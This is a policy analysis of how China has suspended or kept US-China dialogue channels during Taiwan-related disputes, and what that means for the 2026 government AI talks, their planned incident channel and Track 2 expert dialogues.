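China faces no comparable penalty for leaving AI talks. If it stopped attending the SI Dialogue, no Chinese company would lose access to a market. A channel might be more likely to survive a freeze if Chinese firms needed it to get something they wanted, such as American acceptance of a safety test carried out in China, but Washington would have to be willing to grant that.

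### Whether Beijing suspended a hotline

Some press accounts include a military hotline among the channels that China suspended in August 2022. Others are broader, such as an Associated Press report carried in PBS's *Pentagon holds news briefing as top military official meets with Beijing*, which states that Beijing suspended all military contacts.

Both claims go beyond the published measures. No hotline appears on the foreign ministry's list in either language. The only telephone call on it is between theatre commanders, which may have caused the confusion. American officials did not think they had lost the hotline either. The day the list was published, John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, said the measures did not completely remove the chance for senior officers to talk, and he thought some contact remained possible even at the tactical level, according to Defense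 One's *In 'Irresponsible Act,' China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022).

The line may still have been open, but Chinese officials did not respond when their Pentagon counterparts, including Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, called several times during the week of the visit. An American official told Torode that Washington took this as a show of displeasure, not as the end of the channel. On 8 August China's defence ministry accused the Americans of stirring up publicity about the calls, but it did not deny refusing them. Chinese military experts told Global Times that the ministry's reply seemed to confirm the refusals indirectly.

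China already had a habit of not answering US calls before Pelosi's visit, and the crisis made the line even less reliable. Austin had tried for months to arrange a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, before he got one in April 2022.

Over the following year, the two defence ministries gave accounts that seem contradictory. Chinese spokesmen said in December 2022 that working-level communication between the militaries had not been interrupted, according to China Daily, and repeated this in May and August 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2023) says the PLA "largely denied, cancelled, and ignored" regular meetings and American requests to talk. Both accounts can be true, because a few continuing contacts would be enough to support the Chinese claim, and the word "largely" allows for them.

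Beijing did not publicly announce the suspension of any hotline, but it did leave one unanswered. A promise to keep an AI incident line off the next list of countermeasures would therefore not be enough, since China could honour the promise and still not answer calls.

### From permission to the first meetings

Beijing made the three cancellations in response to Pelosi's visit, but later disputes helped keep them in place for more than a year. The dispute over the Chinese balloon followed in February 2023. In June Beijing refused to let its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet Austin in Singapore, and its embassy said that Washington should first lift its sanctions on Li. In late August a Chinese defence ministry spokesman listed three obstacles to talks: American military aid to Taiwan, US patrols near China, and the sanctions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells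 out 'obstacles' to resuming high-level military talks with the US*.

On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to resume all three kinds of military talks. According to the American account of the meeting, which Shattuck quotes, they also welcomed renewed cooperation against drugs, with a new working group, and affirmed the need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI. The official AI dialogue therefore began as part of the agreement that ended the freeze.

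Two weeks after the leaders agreed to resume the channels, China's defence ministry was still speaking of resumption in the future tense, according to CGTN's *China willing to promote sound development of ties between Chinese, U.S. militaries* (2023). The channels then resumed one at a time. The table shows how long each took, counted from 5 August 2022 and from the leaders' agreement.

| Channel | First contact after the freeze | Time since the list | Time since the leaders' agreement |
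|---|---|---|---|
| Call between the two countries' top officers (not on the list) | December 2023 | 16 months | About 1 month |
| DPCT | January 2024 | 17 months | About 2 months |
| MMCA working group | 3–4 April 2024 | 20 months | 4½ months |
| Talk between theatre commanders | September 2024 | 25 months | About 10 months |
| MMCA annual plenary | 6–8 November 2024 | 27 months | Almost 12 months |

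For two of these channels, the last contact before the visit is also known, which gives a fairer measure of the gap. The top officers had last spoken in July 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Brown Speaks With Chinese Counterpart*, so their gap was about 17 months. The MMCA working group had last met by video on 14–16 December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). Its gap was more than 27 months, but the first seven or so were the ordinary interval between meetings, before Pelosi's visit.

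The channels closest to military operations returned last. The most senior officers spoke first, and policy officials met next. The specialists who discuss encounters between ships and aircraft did not meet until April, and the commanders in charge of those ships and aircraft did not speak until September. Even then, the American commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke to General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theatre Command, rather than to the commander of the Eastern Theatre Command, whose ships took part in the exercises around Taiwan in August 2022.

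Perhaps each level needed instructions from the one above before it could set dates and an agenda. If AI talks followed the same sequence, leaders might announce their return at a summit, and technical staff might not meet until four or five months later. Until then, neither side would have anyone to ask about a suspicious intrusion, unless a separate warning line had stayed open.

### Why these eight

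The foreign ministry cited Pelosi's visit as its reason for acting but did not explain why it chose these eight channels. Three explanations are in circulation, and they lead to different expectations for AI.

Shattuck argues that Beijing cut what would hurt Washington more than itself, and the list fits this explanation well. Fentanyl was killing Americans, so China could withdraw its help with little harm to itself. The Biden administration had spoken constantly of "guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict, and the military talks were the closest thing to them. Climate was one of its main priorities. Most of the evidence of what Washington wanted comes from before August 2022, including Kerry's two trips, the earlier deals on fentanyl and Austin's requests in June for better communication. That reduces the risk of circular reasoning, which arises because Washington is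 bound to ask for whatever Beijing has taken away and will then appear to have valued it most.

The climate talks are harder to fit into this pattern. Climate change harms China too, and Campbell complained that stopping the talks would punish the world rather than the United States. But Beijing could continue its own climate policy without them, so in the short run it lost little more than its meetings with Kerry. The same could happen with AI. Chinese leaders might sincerely fear an AI disaster and still think they would lose little by suspending talks, because they could keep regulating their own companies in the meantime.

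A simpler explanation is that China cuts whatever is labelled military. The earlier record supports this, since military contacts suffered in every freeze from 1995 to 2011, and it would explain the three items that Beijing cancelled outright. Chinese officials also had an argument against these talks in particular. Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, accused Washington of creating crises in the name of managing them (Jiang, 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*). A month before the visit, a foreign ministry spokesman had said that the relationship already had guardrails in the three joint communiqués, which deal largely with Taiwan. If Beijing believes that safety talks encourage American ships to come closer, it has a reason to stop them that does not apply to talks on drugs or climate.

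Whether a channel is military is not a reliable guide to whether Beijing will cut it. Five of the eight items were civilian, and Beijing attended a meeting on American defence strategy in December 2022, despite its military subject.

The remaining explanation starts with China's own needs. Beijing kept the talks from which it hoped for lower tariffs, the audit agreement that protected $1.3 trillion of Chinese companies, and the planned meeting between Xi and Biden. Its needs explain these choices better than the military label does, since Beijing also cut many civilian channels. They do not explain why it picked climate and drugs from among the things it could do without. That choice has to be explained by what Washington wanted.

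Shattuck's explanation and the one based on China's needs are therefore best read together. A channel is in danger when losing it would hurt the United States clearly more than China. The audit agreement helps to show that both countries' losses matter. American regulators had wanted access for nearly twenty years, so audits would have been an excellent target if Beijing had considered only what Washington valued. Beijing spared them because ending access would have hurt Chinese firms at least as much as it hurt the United States.

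The most reassuring explanation for AI is that channels are suspended because they are military. The SI Dialogue would then be fairly safe as an offshoot of the trade consultations, and only a part that involved the two defence ministries would be exposed. Shattuck, however, considers AI talks at immense risk after any American gesture towards Taiwan, because he counts them among the Trump administration's priorities, alongside a trade deal. He adds that there is no backup if they stop.

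If China's needs decide whether an AI dialogue survives, its survival depends on what Beijing gets from it, which could change from year to year. Beijing would be reluctant to suspend talks that helped it win relief on tariffs or chips, but not talks that consisted mainly of American warnings about dangerous models. Holding the AI talks alongside the trade negotiations might not help much either, because Beijing could tell He Lifeng to keep discussing tariffs with Bessent and leave AI off the agenda.

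## AI talks and Taiwan arms sales, 2024 to 2026

The AI talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on in November 2023 took six months to arrange. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

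Each government published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The meeting produced no major agreement, and according to Geopolitechs, its purpose was mostly to prepare for later talks. No second meeting was scheduled, so there was none for a freeze to interrupt.

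### Arms control, defence ministers and nuclear weapons

Two months later Beijing did interrupt a closely related set of talks, the consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would hold off on the next round because of recent American arms sales to Taiwan. These sales were small compared with those of 2010 or 2011. In June, for example, the administration had notified Congress of about $360 million in sales of small attack drones and missiles.

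The two governments had held only one such round under Biden, in Washington in November 2023. American officials had since complained that China neither answered their proposals nor agreed to a second meeting, so Beijing was already avoiding the talks when it suspended them. Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, compared China's position to that of Russia, which had also refused to discuss nuclear arms while it was at odds with Washington over other matters.

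That autumn China's response to a larger sale varied by channel. On 25 October the Biden administration approved about $2 billion in arms for Taiwan, including an air defence system the island had not bought before. The MMCA plenary went ahead less than two weeks later. On 16 November Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. Four days later, at a conference in Laos, Austin said that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had declined to meet him. China's defence ministry blamed the arms sales, saying the United States could not harm China's core interests over Taiwan and then expect military exchanges to continue as if nothing had happened.

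Dong had met Austin in Singapore at the end of May, so he did not object to such meetings in general. But by November, Trump had won the presidential election and Austin had two months left in office, so Beijing had very little to lose by refusing to meet him.

In Lima the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the most specific commitment on AI their governments had made together. The United States had adopted the rule for itself in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The presidents did not define "control", set up a way to verify compliance, or arrange a follow-up meeting.

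A freeze cannot interrupt a promise like the Lima statement, because each government can keep it without meeting the other. But the statement did not set up a channel for questions, so an American officer worried about an automated part of China's nuclear forces would have had no one to ask under it.

### Why Geneva had no second round

Taiwan probably was not the main reason. In late August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, and the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time (covered in an earlier Geopolitechs post). Beijing had suspended the arms control talks only six weeks before, and the PLA had held exercises around Taiwan in May, days after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. If Chinese leaders had wanted to use the AI talks to retaliate over Taiwan, they could have refused to agree to a second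 round.

The American election calendar is a better explanation. Sullivan visited about ten weeks before the election, and once it was over, Beijing had little reason to send a delegation to meet officials who were about to leave. The new administration had other priorities in 2025, above all tariffs. Neither government had gained much from the Geneva talks beyond airing complaints about the other, so neither had a strong reason to press for a date for another meeting.

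A bureaucratic difficulty may have added to this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and access to top leaders. The argument concerns the coming talks but applies at least as well to 2024, when a foreign ministry department led one delegation and White House staff co-led the other.

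An indirect role for Taiwan is harder to rule out. A government can decline to name a date without giving a reason, and the dispute over arms sales was worsening in the months when a second round of AI talks might have happened. Still, Beijing openly cited Taiwan as its reason for halting the arms control talks and for Dong's refusal, and it does not seem to have done so for the AI talks.

The gap of more than two years that Xiao notes is therefore best explained by neglect. The SI Dialogue could also lapse through neglect, without any crisis over Taiwan.

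### The package of December 2025

In December 2025 Trump approved arms sales to Taiwan worth $11.1 billion, a figure from a White House official in Focus Taiwan's *Trump soon to decide on Taiwan arms sales* (2026). The sales were worth about thirty times the June 2024 sale that had helped to end the arms control talks. Beijing froze the Chinese assets of American defence companies and executives, and sent the PLA to hold two days of exercises around Taiwan at the end of the month. It seems not to have suspended any government talks in response, but there was no AI dialogue to suspend because none had met for a year and a half.

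The size of an arms sale is evidently a poor predictor of China's response. The rest of the relationship had changed since 2024. By December 2025 the two countries had a truce in their trade war, and Beijing was expecting Trump to visit. Stopping talks would have put the truce and the visit at risk, while China risked very little by sanctioning arms makers that sell nothing to its military.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned him that mistakes over Taiwan could lead to conflict between their countries, according to UA.News' *President Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*, which relays a report in The Japan Times. On the same visit, the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

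Bessent described a narrower purpose, a protocol on good practice that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Terrorists and criminals with such models would threaten both governments, so this is an easier subject than the two countries' use of AI against each other.

### The $14 billion package

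A second, larger package was already waiting for Trump's decision. UA.News reports that it would probably include Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree radar for a layered air defence network that Taiwan calls T-Dome. Taiwan's parliament had passed a defence bill of about $25 billion in May, which should cover the cost.

American officials have given conflicting reasons for the delay. On 21 May 2026 the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told a Senate subcommittee that Washington had paused the package to ensure it had enough munitions for the war with Iran. The next day an unnamed source told Focus Taiwan that the war had nothing to do with it, because such sales take years to process. In early June, after the Beijing summit, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump whether he had decided. He said he was looking at it and still meant to talk to President Lai about the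 sale, according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). Such a conversation might anger Beijing as much as the missiles would.

Trump has also called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good bargaining chip" with Beijing, according to UNN's *Taiwan is awaiting Trump's decision on a $14 billion arms sale*, which draws on Bloomberg. The remark is hard to reconcile with the Six Assurances, American promises to Taiwan from 1982 that include not consulting Beijing about such sales. In May a bipartisan group of senators introduced a resolution reaffirming the assurances and urging the administration to send the package to Congress.

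Beijing's use of linkage has changed too. In the cases from 2007 to 2011, it usually waited until the administration had notified Congress, then halted talks as a punishment. In 2026 it began to act before any decision, to try to prevent a sale. According to press reports in May, China was holding up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, over the pending package. The September threat to cancel Xi's trip to Washington, again according to press reports, came before any approval. Beijing gives up less by making a threat than by freezing talks, because the talks continue if Washington complies. But a threat also commits Beijing more deeply, because it would look weak if the sale went through and it did nothing.

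The sale has not yet gone through. After the September summit, analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) said that Washington might hold off because the presidents were due to meet twice more before the end of the year. In ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), Taiwan's defence minister said that American sales policy had not changed, although the package was still on hold. In early October, a senior American official promised a decision "quite quickly", according to UNN. No decision had come by late October, when another official said the administration had become much more likely to divide the package into several smaller ones.

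Dividing the package might not help. In July 2024 Beijing complained about a series of small sales, and each part of the package would need its own notification to Congress, which would give China several occasions to respond instead of one.

| Taiwan-related act | China's response | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms sales, first half of 2024 | Suspended arms control talks in July | AI talks, for which both sides agreed in August to hold a second round |
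| Sale of about $2 billion, October 2024 | Defence minister refused to meet Austin | MMCA plenary; presidents' meeting in Lima |
| Sales of $11.1 billion, December 2025 | Sanctions on companies and executives; military exercises | Trade talks; presidents' meeting in Beijing |
| Package of $14 billion, pending since at least May 2026 | Reported delay to Colby's visit; reported threat to cancel the Washington summit | Trade talks; presidents' meetings; first session of the new AI talks |
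| Delivery of two F-16V fighters, October 2026 | Protest by the foreign ministry | Presidents' meeting in Shenzhen |

In every row, Beijing kept the leaders' meetings, and everything it stopped was either military or about weapons. It has not stopped the AI talks, but they haven't been running long enough to show that it would keep them in future disputes.

### The first session and the two texts

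Reuters reported in July 2026 that the two governments hoped to hold the new talks before Xi's arrival on 24 September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They met the weekend before the summit, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry disclosed the session several days later. Its spokesman listed the trade topics discussed, including tariff reductions, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of the truce. His only statement about AI was that the two sides had held their first dialogue on it within the trade mechanism, according to Global Times.

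*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in those meetings. Trump wanted little from the talks. He wrote before the summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it exactly where it was, and that China took the same position. Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times.

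The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces the relevant sentences from both, which match so closely that officials must have worked on them together.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
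| Status of the dialogue | The two countries established it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The name may matter least. Trump had started to say "super intelligence" because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and he uses the two to mean the same thing. The name would cause difficulty only if a later American administration took it literally. In the technical literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. An AI agent could break into a hospital without being nearly that capable, so someone reading the term narrowly could argue that the channel did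 not cover the incident. Adding a definition to the agreement would prevent this.

In the American text the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese text the two sides have agreed to create it. A similar difference appeared over the Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts that the presidents had agreed on in May. The White House said in September that the board had started work that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November. So when the White House announces that a body is operating, Chinese officials may think it has not yet met.

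The two texts give the same account of the incident channel, which both describe as still to be set up. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Either channel could exist without the other, but because both came out of the same summit, a government that wanted to repudiate the summit could drop them together.

### What an alert would need

Suppose an American company discovers on a Saturday that one of its AI agents has got into a hospital network in Shanghai. The company first has to tell someone in Washington. Bessent's Treasury runs the talks, but the government's AI testers work at the Commerce Department and its civilian cyber defenders at the Department of Homeland Security. One of these departments has to judge whether the intrusion is serious enough to report to China. Someone then has to write a message that gives a Chinese engineer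 enough detail to act on but reveals no more about the American system than the government is willing to disclose. Finally, the message has to go to an office in China where someone with the right training is on duty that weekend.

The two governments have not said publicly how they would take any of these steps, and Berkowitz points out that even the kind of notice each would give is unclear. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that EconoTimes summarises, adds that they have no shared idea of how to respond to a notice. This last gap could do the most harm, because the two governments could misunderstand each other even after a warning arrived. If the hospital's operators received the American message and disconnected their systems, Washington could see this as a sensible precaution or as preparation for a counterattack.

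Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel suits accidents better because the government that owns the faulty system usually has the facts and, if it is sensible, wants the other side to have them. After a deliberate attack by criminals, each government may have only part of the evidence and will wonder whether the other is behind it. Officials could make progress by starting with accidents alone, but they would need a way to tell accidents from attacks early on.

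Staffing might be the easiest matter to settle. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that the staff could work from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China believes it can still catch up with the United States in AI. But he expects the talks to help each government understand the risks. If he is right, China will have little reason to cut off the dialogue, and a freeze would do little harm.

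### Shenzhen, November 2026

In his 10 November speech, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to discuss model testing and how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, carries his remarks as reported by Reuters, and they describe the agreement in more than one way. In one version, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another, no major military operation should begin without a human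 involved.

Armed forces use AI to sort images, guide drones and defend ships against missiles that arrive within seconds. A rule covering any military decision would apply to all of these uses, and in some cases it would be hard to follow without turning the systems off. A rule covering only the start of major operations would forbid almost nothing that either military does now, since no government is likely to let software begin a war. The narrower rule is more plausibly what two presidents could settle in an hour that also covered trade and Taiwan.

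The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump their countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". That statement is a proposal and does not mention the military. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

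The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons than the Lima statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. The White House published the Lima wording in a formal summary, and the Chinese summary used similar wording. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is an American cabinet member's television interview, so a Chinese official who disliked the rule could say that Xi had never accepted it.

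It is unclear whether the AI session due in November took place. As of 17 November, the day before APEC opened, the two governments had not announced a date. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it immediately, as they had in September, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the next exchange. They may also have held no session that month. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, and that alone could have soured a technical meeting.

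If the session did not happen, Taiwan is an unlikely reason, because the presidents were on good terms that week and Trump had approved no new sale. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was planning another for a working group on agriculture (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The people who were supposed to discuss AI incidents had no public schedule.

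### The trade talks as host

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the trade consultations, so the AI talks have had a powerful official on each side from the start. Using the trade teams seemed practical because they had a relatively frequent and stable channel after many rounds of negotiation, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai written before the two governments had settled who would take part. The Geneva talks had relied on diplomats and science officials, who had no comparable series of meetings to which they could add a session on AI.

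China also has something to lose if the trade talks stop. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two governments are negotiating tariff reductions on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, which Chinese exporters want. Beijing did not suspend its economic dialogues in 2008, 2010, 2011 or 2022. The trade truce also held in December 2025, when Washington approved its largest arms package for Taiwan up to that time.

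Moving the AI talks under trade protects them better against an arms sale but exposes them to trade disputes that have nothing to do with Taiwan. In October 2025 Trump threatened to call off a meeting with Xi because Beijing had announced new controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The presidents still met. If a trade dispute of that kind had lasted, an AI dialogue inside the trade consultations would have stopped along with them, while one that diplomats ran separately might have continued.

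Another danger is that the two sides could bargain over warnings about AI incidents. According to the Fudan University analysis, the dialogue is likely to lean towards trade-related issues such as export controls. That would appeal to Chinese negotiators, because the chips their companies need to train advanced models are what they most want from Washington. If they offered prompt warnings in return for easier access to chips, warnings would become a concession to withhold until Washington eased that access. Withholding concessions is normal in a tariff negotiation, but it would be absurd to withhold an alert about a hospital.

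The Geneva talks weaken this objection. Diplomats led them, and the Chinese delegation still complained about American restrictions, so Beijing can connect AI safety with chips without a trade negotiator in charge. The trade setting mainly changes what can happen after such a complaint, since Bessent and He have other things to offer each other.

This could even make the channel stronger. Chinese companies' need for the 2022 audit agreement protected it, and their need for chips might protect an AI dialogue that got them some. But Washington is moving in the opposite direction. In the same interview on 20 November, Bessent said that AI competition would not affect the military understanding and that the United States would impose proper chip restrictions. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China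 could buy under licence, and Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to build their own chips.

Bessent does not control the chip rules, the policy Beijing would most like to change. The Commerce Department writes them, and he had voiced disagreements about them with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that he later played down. Congress may set the rules itself. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expects it to pass a series of bills on chip exports in the coming months, according to Fakti's *Expert*. A host who can offer little on chips can still offer tariff cuts, but China can pursue those through the Board of Trade without discussing AI.

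Trade negotiators can keep a meeting on the calendar and get quick answers from their presidents, but they lack the technical expertise to read server logs. The two governments could schedule the AI talks alongside the trade consultations and still send separate specialists, with instructions to leave chips to others. The September texts neither prevent nor require this.

### The missing test

Between the agreement of 25 September and the end of the Shenzhen summit, Washington approved no major arms sale to Taiwan. Trump had not yet signed the $14 billion package. No American politician of Pelosi's rank seems to have visited the island in those weeks. Smaller sales and visits may have occurred, since they attract less notice. The only clear irritant was the delivery of the two F-16V fighters, which drew only a routine protest.

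The AI channel survived October and November, but it remains untested because nothing happened in those months that would normally have led Beijing to close it. The analysts in Taipei suspected that the White House held back the arms package to protect the presidents' meetings. If they were right, the meetings also protected the AI talks by removing the trigger for a freeze, and that protection will last only while another meeting is planned.

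Xi is due in Miami in December for the Group of 20 (G20) summit, his fourth meeting with Trump in 2026. Cooper called the arms package probably the most important issue to watch. He did not expect an announcement on it for at least a month after Shenzhen and thought it could come after the G20. The trade truce runs out a few weeks after the G20, so Beijing would have the least to lose by reacting if Washington approved the package in late December or January. Earlier freezes were short when a leaders' visit was approaching. If the presidents leave Miami without a date for their next meeting, a new freeze would have no such deadline.

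The Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, so from January the Speaker will belong to the party opposed to the president, as Gingrich did when he visited Taipei in 1997. Beijing largely tolerated that visit and might tolerate another. But a visit in the spring of 2027, after a large arms sale and with the truce expired, would take place in much worse conditions.

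## Dialogues led by scientists and former officials

American and Chinese experts began meeting about AI more than four years before their governments did, and they kept meeting during the two years when the governments held no AI talks. If a Taiwan crisis halted the official dialogue, these Track 2 talks would be the most likely to continue, because stopping them would put little pressure on Washington. How much they could achieve then would depend on whether anyone in either government was still listening to the participants.

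### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

The best-documented series grew out of a conference that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held in July 2019. After a session there on AI, people from the Brookings Institution suggested a bilateral dialogue to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described these origins in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), a Brookings panel discussion. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, said there that he had feared an arms race in which neither government knew what the other intended, and that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and spread from there.

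Fu led the talks at first with John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, later took over the American delegation. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

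A round usually lasts a day or two and brings together 20 to 30 people, sometimes more. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team, mostly academics but including two retired senior colonels, and notes that "a few important team members" preferred to stay anonymous. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese project team in 2021, works at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The Chinese team is therefore closer to its armed forces than the label "Track 2" suggests, which is useful if the aim is to reach Chinese military planners. At least one American AI company has also taken part. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic moderated a session on military uses at the Milan round (CISS 2023).

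Before the early rounds, each team sent the other short papers on how it understood the subject. Meserole thought the most valuable papers were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe China does not know about these failures, they may expect it to deploy unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. A Chinese paper that describes the failures accurately gives them less reason to do so.

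Participants spend much of each round on definitions and scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford designed many of the scenarios, and she wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each side feared most. The fifth round covered five cases in which autonomous weapons or AI might escalate a conflict, according to CISS. The organisers left time for private conversations and dinners, and at first they kept publicity to a minimum.

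### What the dialogue has produced

Its most tangible product is a glossary. The two teams proposed 64 Chinese and 42 American terms, and CISS (2023) counted 25 that overlapped. Each team set out how its own government's documents define a term, so that readers can compare the two definitions. The teams did not try to write a shared one. Dong Ting of CISS said that for "meaningful human control", for example, the teams wanted to understand why their definitions differed, even if they could not agree on one.

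Brookings (2024) published the first version of the AI glossary on 30 August 2024, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. At one new term in ten months, the glossary will fall behind the technology. Xiao Qian pointed out that the five official nuclear powers needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms, but nuclear weapons were not changing from month to month. The AI glossary has at least moved closer to the subject of the official talks. At the twelfth round of the dialogue, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The governments still need a threshold for reporting an AI incident, and experts who have spent years comparing definitions could draft one.

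The teams also agreed, months before Biden and Xi did in Lima, that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl described the presidents' statement as endorsing an idea the dialogue had identified. The timing supports his account, but the United States had already adopted the rule for itself. The dialogue probably helped most by showing American officials that China might accept the rule.

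In January 2026 Brookings published essays by members of both teams about criminals and terrorists who might use AI. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposed common safety guidelines, so that an attacker blocked by an American model could not turn to a Chinese one. He also wanted the governments to share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and to set up emergency lines in case an attacker made an intrusion appear to come from the other country. Qi Haotian of Peking University agreed on the danger but wanted to begin with small, narrow projects, including joint scenario exercises in Track 2 talks. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubted that such measures would be enough while the major powers were using the same technologies against each other. He ended by urging China and Taiwan to find an arrangement both could accept.

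Four months later, Bessent gave the planned official talks much the same purpose. Officials could have reached the idea without the Brookings essays. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, describe another cause, the alarm in Washington over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

### Meetings held during a freeze

| Round | Date | Place |
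|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich |
| 3 | 31 October 2020 | Online |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and September 2023 | Uncertain |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice |
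| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich |
| 13 and 14 | By June 2026 | Uncertain |

The dialogue met before Biden and Xi ended the freeze that followed Pelosi's visit. Its last dated round before the visit was the online meeting that CISS (2022) describes. The next contact with a firm date was a video meeting of the terminology group on 10 August 2023, according to CISS (2023). The group met again on 19 September, and the Milan round followed ten days later. The leaders did not agree to reopen the military talks until 15 November.

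The length of the pause in the dialogue depends on when the seventh round took place. If the teams held it in early 2023, they lost little time, but if they held it before Pelosi's visit, the gap was at least a year. The Milan meeting is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by September 2023 both governments were seeking better relations.

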